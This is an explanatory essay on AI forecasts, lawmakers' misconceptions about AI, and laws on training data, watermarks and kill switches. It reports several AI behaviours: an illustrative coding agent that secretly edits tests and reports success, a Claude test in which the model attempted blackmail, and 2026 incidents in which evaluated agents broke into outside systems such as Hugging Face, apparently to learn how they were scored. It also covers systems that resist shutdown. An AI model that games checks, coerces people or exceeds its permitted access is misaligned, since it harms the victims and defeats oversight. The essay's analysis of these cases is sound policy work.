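Non-specialists are likely to encounter one LEAP result in its original, mistaken form. Panellists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute first announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

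The survey asked panellists what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". A panellist could be certain of that percentage without believing that the rapid scenario had a 23% chance of happening. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report and launch post after readers objected, including a blogger called titotal, who published a full analysis of the error.

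Critics also complained that even the "slow" scenario, which described the least progress of any option, was ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the closest match, so anyone who expected less could choose "slow", and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The reply is reasonable, but the labels may still have influenced what people considered slow.

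The wording of a question can greatly change people's forecasts. In an earlier study by the same institute, people asked for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100 gave a median answer of 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The effect is probably largest for tiny probabilities. It is much smaller for questions with a measurable answer, such as a test score, which is a reason to give the FrontierMath and METR results more weight than the scenarios.

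### What specialists expect next

The forecasters all underestimated the pace of progress over the past year, but they disagree about the coming years. Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which LEAP defines as a system that outperforms a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median forecast for when they would agree, if they do, was 2050.

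*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median forecast in surveys of AI researchers had moved from 2061 to 2047 by 2023. The new date was 24 years away, which should arouse some suspicion. The paper raises the question of whether researchers were learning from events or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

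The group's main reason is a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If AI already speeds up AI research, each improvement brings the next one sooner. The group then extended several trends, including the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

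The argument relies heavily on one report, whose authors would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Only three months earlier, the same group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported that their forecast dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". To their credit, they acknowledge that the most aggressive version of their model at that time gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer. Because their forecast changed this much in three months, it could change again, in either direction.

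Even people who share concerns about AI disagree about timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimates the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. The same post reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

The sceptics include Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a new capability changes the world only after people build products on it and organisations then reorganise their work around those products, a process that took decades with electricity. They also doubt that test scores are a good measure of how useful AI is in real jobs. Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, objects to the idea of AGI. He argues that nobody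 has defined it coherently, that AI systems pursue goals people set for them, and that physical limits and existing laws would constrain any system that went wrong.

The flat employment and output figures support Narayanan and Kapoor, but the revenue figures count somewhat against them because customers are adopting AI faster than forecasters expected. Neither set of figures settles their dispute with the AI Futures Project, which is about whether AI research needs the wider economy at all. If a company can automate its own research, capabilities could advance quickly while hospitals and law firms are still learning to use last year's models. If research depends on slow experiments, scarce chips or feedback from real users, that advance will take much longer. Mueller's objection is stronger against claims that AGI will arrive at a single moment than against a forecast about one occupation,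 such as AI research.

### What a non-specialist can infer

Experts who forecast 2027 and 2050 disagree less than they seem to, though a lawmaker who hears both dates might conclude that nobody knows anything. Part of the gap exists because the experts are predicting different things, such as AI that can replace AI researchers and AI that can replace every office worker. Some of it also comes from when they were asked. LEAP's experts answered in the spring, before the Millennium proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. A six-month-old AI forecast may be out of date for reasons its author would readily accept.

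Past forecasts also suggest how to adjust new ones. The typical expert has expected AI's test scores and the length of tasks it can do to rise more slowly than they did, so it makes sense to expect results earlier than the median expert forecast. Company leaders have expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. People without technical training can look up a trend and extend it, and individual experts have not reliably done better. A trend can break, but someone who predicts a break should be able to explain why.

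Past accuracy is less useful for deciding whom to trust about catastrophe. In the tournament, the people with the best short-term scores were about as worried about long-term risks as the others. Skill at forecasting technology also does not carry over to everything that AI affects. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that an early scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was mostly right about the technology and mostly wrong about politics and culture. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to ask such forecasters what AI will be able to do in three years, but much less reason to defer to them on how voters, companies or foreign governments will respond.

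## How mistaken beliefs about AI change which risks are debated

A false belief about AI can distort a debate even when everyone reasons sensibly from it. Someone who thinks programmers wrote a chatbot's answers will expect the company to fix a harmful answer by deleting a line of code, and so will see the problem as a routine product fault that hardly needs a hearing. People's beliefs about how a system works influence what they think caused a problem and how they think it could be fixed, which in turn affects whether policymakers take up the issue and how they classify it.

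| Belief | Inferred cause of harm | Inferred remedy | Likely place on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone programmed the behaviour | A bad line of code | Order the company to delete it | Routine product fault |
| Only a conscious or malicious system can deceive | None, since machines are neither | None | Science fiction |
| The chatbot I tried was poor, so AI is weak | Minor errors | Wait and see | Low |
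| The product does what its seller says | The way people use it | Rules on ethical use | High, but under the wrong heading |

Campaigners who meet lawmakers supply most of the evidence that lawmakers hold the beliefs about programming, consciousness and poor chatbots. Their accounts document the beliefs, but the effect of those beliefs on policy is only inferred. The evidence on sellers' claims is stronger because audits and court cases recorded what officials did.

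### "Someone programmed it, so someone can delete it"

Leticia García Martínez, an adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, gave 140 introductory briefings to UK parliamentarians and their staff between September 2024 and February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that parliamentarians were "very surprised" to learn that no engineer programs AI systems to deceive people or resist shutdown. The post also quotes a Washington campaigner who, in February 2025, met a member of Congress unaware that people cannot simply read how a language model works.

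The belief is true of many older programs. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a web page by campaigners against superhuman AI, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant. Language models are different because, as researcher Josh Batson put it on a Lawfare podcast, they "aren't programmed".

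Researchers can alter a trained model, but much less precisely than they could delete a line of code. In one technique, they record the activity of certain components while the model handles one prompt, insert that activity while it handles another, and see how the response changes. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers have used this technique to find where a model stores certain facts. But editing another part of the model sometimes changes the same knowledge, so finding where a fact is stored does not mean engineers can delete it there.

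Companies can fix some bad behaviour quickly by writing ordinary code around a model, such as filters that block certain requests, but they can't fix all of it this way. A lawmaker who assumes they can may propose ordering companies to remove deception, and see no need to fund research on it or to ask whether a company should release a system whose behaviour it cannot predict.

García Martínez describes no bill or vote that depended on the misconception. More than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's campaign by February 2026. In its briefings, ControlAI corrected the misconception but also showed them a warning about extinction signed by Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies, so nobody can tell how much of the support came from the correction.

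Some lawmakers already understand that engineers don't write every rule an AI system follows. At a House hearing in mid-2025, Representative Nathaniel Moran said that "the system itself effectively writes the rules", according to Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Moran then asked what would happen when AI systems could do their own research and development, a question that makes little sense to someone who believes otherwise.

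People who learn that engineers don't write an AI model's answers may wrongly conclude that nobody is responsible for them. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, complains that talk of superhuman AI obscures the part companies play in setting a system's goals and biases. A company still chooses the training data and the rewards, and decides when to release the model.

### "It would have to be conscious or evil"

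Some people assume that an AI system must be conscious or evil to scheme (covertly pursue a goal against its developer's wishes). *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) lists this among the misconceptions that "quietly derail" a conversation.

An AI system can scheme without being conscious. Suppose developers reward a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. An agent that secretly edits the tests and reports success earns the same reward as one that does the work. If nobody notices, training reinforces the cheating, whether or not the agent feels anything. A regulator can therefore require tests for deception without taking a position on machine consciousness.

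Someone who thinks deception needs a mind, and is sure that machines have none, has no reason to fund tests for deception in AI systems. They may also trust a system because it behaves well under inspection, although a deceptive system would behave well then too.

At the 2025 hearing, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip that he described as showing a "rogue AI army". Representative Neal Dunn asked about an Anthropic test in which its model Claude had tried to blackmail an engineer. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, tried to reassure him by describing the company's safety testing, but Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". The clip encourages people to look for a hostile machine. Dunn's question is more useful to a legislator because it concerns a behaviour that someone observed and can test for again.

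Science fiction can lead people to dismiss some risks, but it may also make others more believable. Salvaggio thinks that warnings about existential risk persuade lawmakers partly because decades of films and plays have prepared them to believe such stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative dangers more vivid, but finds that researchers have not yet established how much this affects the debate.

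Describing AI in human terms can also obscure a practical question. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because of its own conclusions about "moral" behaviour. A model can refuse an order without having moral convictions, since developers train models to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon could ask the developer which requests those are and test the model before relying on it. McGuire may have had this in mind, but a listener who pictured a machine with a conscience would probably not think to check the Pentagon's contract with the developer.

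### "The chatbot I tried was poor"

A parliamentary staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT is "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She found that view relatively common.

Casually using a chatbot is a poor way to judge frontier models, and a poor way to judge severe risk even if the chatbot is typical of them. A system that fails 99% of the time is useless as an assistant, but if a criminal can cheaply set it to attack 10,000 companies, it will break into about 100 of them. For many kinds of misuse, the risk depends largely on how much damage the rare successes can do.

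The April roundtable shows how lawmakers can take up a severe risk from an AI model they have not used. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on Representative Dave Min's website, many members worried about Anthropic's Mythos model. The company had limited it to selected customers because of its apparent ability to hack banks and government agencies. Few members can have tried it, so their concern must have come mainly from Anthropic's disclosures.

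García Martínez jokes that a robot doing a backflip gives people more of a gut-level sense of what is coming than any polished pitch. That is probably true, but a backflip is not evidence about AI hacking or deception, so a lawmaker who changes their mind after seeing one has no better reason for the new view.

It is unknown whether disappointing chatbots have delayed any law. Lawmakers also have reasons for inaction that are unrelated to AI's capabilities. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company were developing a dangerous system, "the board will stop it". Others felt that a country unable to keep videos of suicides off the internet had no hope of controlling something as powerful as advanced AI. Even people who understand the technology well can hold these beliefs about companies and governments.

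### "It does what the seller says"

The belief that AI products work as their sellers claim often goes unnoticed because critics of AI share it. Someone who objects that a crime-prediction system threatens civil liberties may be assuming that it can predict crime. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, call this the functionality assumption. They argue that policymakers debate whether a product's use is ethical without first asking whether it works.

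They started with a database of more than 800 AI controversies, kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology's failure had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No system could do the job, or the necessary data will never exist | Judging from a face whether someone is a criminal |
| Engineering failures | Developers make mistakes in the design, data or testing, or leave out safety features | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, built after discarding two-thirds of the records |
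| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions or uses that its developers did not plan for | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photos in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication failures | The seller overstates or misdescribes what the product can do | ScaleFactor's accounting "AI", where dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand |

The researchers selected cases because something had gone wrong, so the collection shows how AI products fail but doesn't measure how often they do. Most of the cases also predate chatbots. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later applied the same classes to general-purpose AI.

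The classes need different remedies. More data or better engineers may fix a badly built product, but nothing will fix one designed to do the impossible, so the sensible policy is not to buy it. An ethics review can miss both problems. Raji and colleagues note that audits of hiring software mainly check that it selects people from protected groups at no less than 80% of the rate for others, and rarely check whether it picks good employees. Software that chose applicants at random would normally pass the first check.

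The clearest documented example of harm is a British immigration case. After the BBC found cheating in English tests for student visas, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the test for someone else. It labelled 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid" and 39% "questionable". The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government's spending, found that the Home Office lacked the expertise to validate the results. The Home Office started cancelling visas before it had obtained an expert opinion on the quality of the evidence.

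Experts later disagreed about the method's error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. At those rates, between about 340 and 10,000 of the roughly 34,000 "invalid" results would have been false accusations. Of 12,500 people who appealed against immigration decisions, 3,600 won, though only some did so by disproving the cheating allegation. The case shows the link to policy because officials acted on a product's output before anyone independent had checked it. A debate about whether the government should analyse students' voices would have missed the main problem.

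Trust in an automated system can also make a seemingly sensible remedy ineffective. Idaho let people appeal cuts to their assistance, but the officials who heard the appeals said they lacked the authority and expertise to question the system's result.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's facial recognition product, at its default settings, to compare photos of members of Congress with a set of police mugshots. The product wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but its own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it had not known that the setting needed changing.

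People who agree that a product failed may still favor different remedies. In slides about working on AI legislation for Senator Kelly, Wagstaff (2025) quotes lawyers who blamed a "good-faith mistake" after trusting an AI tool that had invented court cases. Wagstaff uses the episode to argue for a bill on consumer AI literacy, which would help users avoid such mistakes. Raji and colleagues put more of the burden on sellers, pointing out that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving that the company intended to deceive.

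### Do warnings about the future distract from present harms?

People can overestimate what AI will do in the future, just as they can be wrong about what it does today. Many critics say the resulting fear of superintelligence draws attention away from harms that are already happening. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) gives two examples. Voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI developers in 2023 applied only to models more powerful than any then available. And when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to Congress, he avoided hard questions about current products by talking about hypothetical ones.

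O'Shaughnessy also worries that fear of superintelligence moves decisions into security forums, where civil rights groups are not represented. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee made a similar argument, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

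In the Chatham House paper *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, Holland Michel (2023) mainly criticises exaggerated expectations of AI. He argues that governments assume AI is truly intelligent, that more data always improves it, that countries are in a race to develop it, and that engineers can build ethics into it. A government that believes all this may collect too much personal data and overlook the technology's failures, even if its officials don't worry about AI causing human extinction.

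These arguments describe what could happen, and the examples that support them have other explanations. Altman had a commercial reason to steer the conversation away from copyright and privacy, whatever anyone believed about superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by increasing hype and investment. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment, which in turn increased concern about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did increase hype, the claim would still need evidence that the hype reduced attention to present harms.

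Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the best test of the claim so far, three survey experiments reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people online between February and June 2024, all American except 1,500 Britons in the second study. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first study then rated what AI could cause. Those in the second rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and those in the third answered all three questions.

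If the headlines about extinction distracted people, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

| Effect of the extinction headlines on ratings | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
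| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and five of the six effects on worry about immediate harms were positive. The exception, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and Study 3, with 4,800 people, did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that Study 3's results are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

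In Study 3, every group also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a message test with 1,063 people by staff of advocacy and policy groups, fits this result. It concludes that nearby harms, such as losing work, raise concern, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. Warnings that mobilise few people are unlikely to draw many away from other causes.

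The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines do not make individuals care less about present harms, but they do not measure what happens to funding, hearing time or regulators' priorities. Participants could give every harm a ten, but a committee's time is limited, and an afternoon spent on superintelligence is not available for bias in hiring.

Evidence about institutions is mixed. The October 2023 US executive order on AI came after months of public warnings about extinction, and it still covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs. The UK's AI Safety Summit a few days later fits O'Shaughnessy's worry better, because it focused on the dangers of the most advanced models.

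At the roundtable of 16 April 2026, members raised pornographic fakes, AI's energy use, its role in the war with Iran, and federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. Representative Eli Crane also asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered that he did not think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. Talk of extinction clearly did not stop members from discussing present harms, though one meeting cannot show which concerns will lead to laws.

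Competition with China may push more topics out of the debate than the risk of extinction does. The Office of Rep. Burlison announced the roundtable under the title "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", and its chairmen wanted to hear how to promote American dominance and remove obstacles to growth. Mowshowitz found that most of the 2025 hearing was also about beating China. Present harms and loss of control both had to compete with that subject for attention. This is closer to Holland Michel's complaint about the "race" than to O'Shaughnessy's about superintelligence.

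The distraction claim also assumes that loss of control is a future problem. In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fear of it "extremely premature", reasoning that AI has to work before it can work too well. Then in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluators scored them. Anthropic disclosed four other cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

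These agents were competent enough to get into other organisations' computers, but they were also unreliable and did so when nobody wanted them to. Raji and colleagues had treated competence and unreliability as alternatives. Their classes of failure hold up better than their forecast, since accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet is an ordinary engineering failure.

The break-ins are present harms with identifiable victims, and also small examples of the loss of control that the critics wanted lawmakers to consider later. They do not show that AI will cause human extinction, and O'Shaughnessy acknowledged that evidence for superintelligence might appear one day. A committee investigating the break-ins would have to ask why the isolation failed, which is a question about product safety, and whether isolation would hold against a more capable model.

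## How laws deal with safeguards that may not be buildable

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, began with a requirement for error-free training data and later added one for marks on AI-made content. American lawmakers have twice proposed requiring an off switch. In each case, engineers can deliver only part of what the public demand implies, and the drafters had to decide what to do about the rest.

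### Training data without errors

An AI system trained on flawed records tends to repeat their errors. If a hospital's records miss many heart attacks in women, a system trained on them will probably miss many too. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act therefore required the data used to develop "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete".

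Nobody can deliver a large dataset that is free of errors. In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had relied on for a decade. People who check labels also make mistakes, and they disagree with each other. When two radiologists read a scan differently, there may be no agreed label to use as the correction.

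Engineers can provide a measured error rate, but finding no errors in a sample does not prove that the rest of the data has none, as with tests of a medical chatbot. If a company checks 1,000 records at random out of ten million and finds no mistakes, up to about 30,000 could still be wrong. Checking 10,000 would lower that limit to about 3,000, at ten times the cost, so someone has to decide when to stop. Even perfect data would not guarantee a perfect model, as Kalai and colleagues proved for language models.

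The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Baker Botts, required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors". This shifted the requirement from the condition of the data to the work of checking it, which a company can show to an inspector. The final Article 10 again requires the datasets themselves to be free of errors and complete, but only "to the best extent possible" given what the system is meant to do.

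The qualifier makes the duty achievable but vague. Read literally, the duty is still very strict, because a company can almost always check another thousand records, but a loose reading permits whatever the company was already doing. Parliament's wording would probably have been easier to enforce, though someone would also have to interpret "appropriately".

On the European Commission's web page *Article 10*, the summary above the final text states that datasets must be "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The page includes a warning that its summaries are not legally binding, but a campaigner or small company that reads only the summary will believe the law contains a requirement that legislators removed.

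Checking for bias raises a legal problem of feasibility. To find out whether a hiring system treats ethnic groups differently, a company usually needs to know the applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law restricts. The AI Act allowed makers of high-risk systems to use such data under strict conditions. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended that permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to other AI systems. Organisations must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

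The Omnibus also postponed Article 10 and the other requirements for high-risk systems, which were to apply from 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. One stated reason is that companies would otherwise have had to comply before the technical standards explaining how to do so were finished.

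A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, is responsible for writing those standards. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), a set of slides presented on behalf of one of the committee's working groups, sets out the wording of Article 10. Davenport, an academic at the University of Bath, convenes that group. Much of what "best extent possible" means in practice will depend on unelected and little-known people like him.

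Most systems already on sale when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt from Article 10 for years if its maker makes no such change. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

### Marking what AI makes

People ask for marking because they want to know whether AI made a picture or text. Engineers can attach a signed record, called metadata, to a file to state which tool made it. This metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose, since a screenshot does not copy it, and plain text in a chat window cannot carry it.

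A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In one common method for text, a secret key divides the vocabulary in two before each word, and the model chooses words from one half, the "green" list, slightly more often. Someone with the key can count the green words. Suppose 70% of a chatbot's words are green, against 50% in human writing. A 20-word chatbot reply would typically have 14 green words, but about 6% of human texts of that length would have at least as many by chance. A 200-word reply would typically have 140, and fewer than one in ten million human texts of that length would have as many.

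Watermarks work badly on short passages. They also weaken when someone rewrites the text, because each replacement word has only a 50% chance of being one the watermark favors. A factual answer leaves the model little choice of words, so there is little room for a watermark.

Google DeepMind tested a text watermark on nearly 20 million replies from its Gemini chatbot and reported in 2024 that users noticed no loss of quality. Google acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation greatly reduces the detector's confidence score. For images, Kassis and Hengartner at the University of Waterloo described an attack in 2025 that cut the best detection rate among the watermarks they tested to 43%. So watermarks can identify a lot of ordinary AI content, but they are unreliable when someone is trying to hide its origin.

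Other detectors need no mark because they look for the style of AI writing. Early ones were poor. OpenAI's detector, released in 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. The same year, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. By 2025, Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested almost never missed AI text or flagged human text. The early failures therefore don't show how accurate the best current tools are, but a new model or a new rewriting program can make any detector less accurate.

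Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that offer generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-made. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. From this wording alone, a company would have to guess how much marking is enough.

A voluntary code published on 10 June 2026 gives an answer. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. The code's drafters concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), a law firm's guide,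 describes what companies that sign have to do:

- For most content, they use at least two layers of marking: signed metadata and a watermark that people cannot see.
- For free-form text, one layer is enough.
- They offer a way to detect their marks, normally free of charge, though they may restrict a text detector to verified experts.
- By 2 February 2027, they adopt a way for watermark detection to work across companies.

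The law firm Freshfields points out that the first draft required several layers without specifying them. The final version also tells companies which measures are compulsory. Slaughter and May, another law firm, explains that "will" marks a mandatory measure, "encouraged" a recommended one and "may" an optional one. This is an improvement on "as far as technically feasible", because an inspector can check whether a picture carries two marks.

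The February deadline is riskier. DLA Piper notes that the standards needed for interoperability do not yet exist, apart from signed metadata. Until they do, a journalist checking a suspicious picture may have to try each company's detector separately.

The marking duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Signing the code does not prove compliance, and a company can comply by another method. A missing mark is weak evidence that a person made the content, since a forger can use a model that adds no mark.

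California's AI Transparency Act, signed in 2024, deals with the weakness of text watermarks by leaving text out. It covers images, video and audio from generators with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must offer a free detection tool and embed a hidden disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Leaving out text spares companies a duty they could meet only badly, but it means the law doesn't help a teacher who suspects that a student's essay was written by AI.

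### What a flag from a detector means

Even a good detector can produce many false accusations when AI-written texts are rare. Imagine a detector that catches 90% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. A university runs it on 10,000 essays:

| | If 10% are AI-written | If 2% are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 180 of 200 |
| Human essays wrongly flagged | 90 of 9,000 | 98 of 9,800 |
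| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 35% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. The second column has fewer AI essays to catch and slightly more human essays to flag by mistake, so more than a third of the accused students are innocent. Cutting wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% of human essays would reduce that share to about 5%. For accusations, a low rate of false alarms therefore matters more than catching every AI text.

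Lawmakers who do not know this may set the wrong target. If 2% of essays are AI-written, a program that never flags anything would satisfy a rule that detectors must be "98% accurate". A useful rule would set separate limits for missed AI texts and false alarms. It would also specify what a flag may be used for, since a 35% chance that the flag is wrong may be tolerable for a second look but not for expelling a student.

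### An off switch

The phrase "kill switch" suggests a single button, but it covers tasks that differ greatly in difficulty:

| Task | Can engineers do it now? | California's SB 1047 | Federal AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model on servers the company controls | Yes, but users lose the service | Required | Required |
| Recall copies that others have downloaded | No | Not required | Not required |
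| Stop a system that interferes with shutdown | Yes, if the switch is out of its reach; uncertain for more capable systems | Reportable if it raised the risk of severe harm | Reportable, and grounds for a shutdown order |

Companies already stop and replace models on their own servers. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users too much. The difficulty is that a sudden shutdown could do harm if a hospital or a bank has built its systems on the model. Both bills required the people in charge to consider disruption to critical infrastructure.

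A downloaded model is a file that people can run on their own computers, without an internet connection, and copy for others. A website can stop offering the file, but that doesn't remove the copies people already have. Anyone who wants control over such a model has to decide before its release whether to publish it.

The main dispute about the shutdown rule in SB 1047 was whether developers could build what it required. SB 1047 was a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), an amendment of 20 June 2024 limited the shutdown duty for copies and modified versions to those "controlled by a developer", but set no such limit for "a covered model". Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher at Stanford, then objected that the rule would kill open-source AI because developers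 cannot control models after releasing them.

Some people called Li's claim a misrepresentation. Brookings considers the case ambiguous, and the amendment's wording gives Li some support. Legislators then added the missing limit. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed, a "full shutdown" means stopping the model's training and every copy that the developer controls, which engineers can do.

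Specialists can also misunderstand the law, as the response to the same bill shows. Researchers at Caltech objected that it was "virtually impossible" to certify that no possible use of a model would cause catastrophe. They were right about the engineering, but the bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty. Legislators still replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which Brookings expects to mean less rigour about safety but more legal certainty.

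Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that a shutdown was impossible.

Two years later, on 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face two days earlier. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes Lieu calling the bill a response to a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

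The bill might not have covered that break-in. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a "controlled environment", and that the test stopped being one once agents entered another company's computers. But the bill might still not apply, because nobody outside OpenAI had access to the model. The timing explains the mismatch, since the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

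The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to remain able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if their operator earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After an incident, the department could order a shutdown and fine a company that disobeyed up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so that it could later restart the model.

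The bill would probably not cover a company that only publishes a model for download, because it applies to systems that others reach through a hosted service or something similar. The department would have to consider how companies release their weights when it updates the definitions each year, but no rule it writes can recall files that people have already downloaded. Lieu seems to have in mind models that companies keep on servers they control, since *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) bases the urgency on "advanced closed-weight models".

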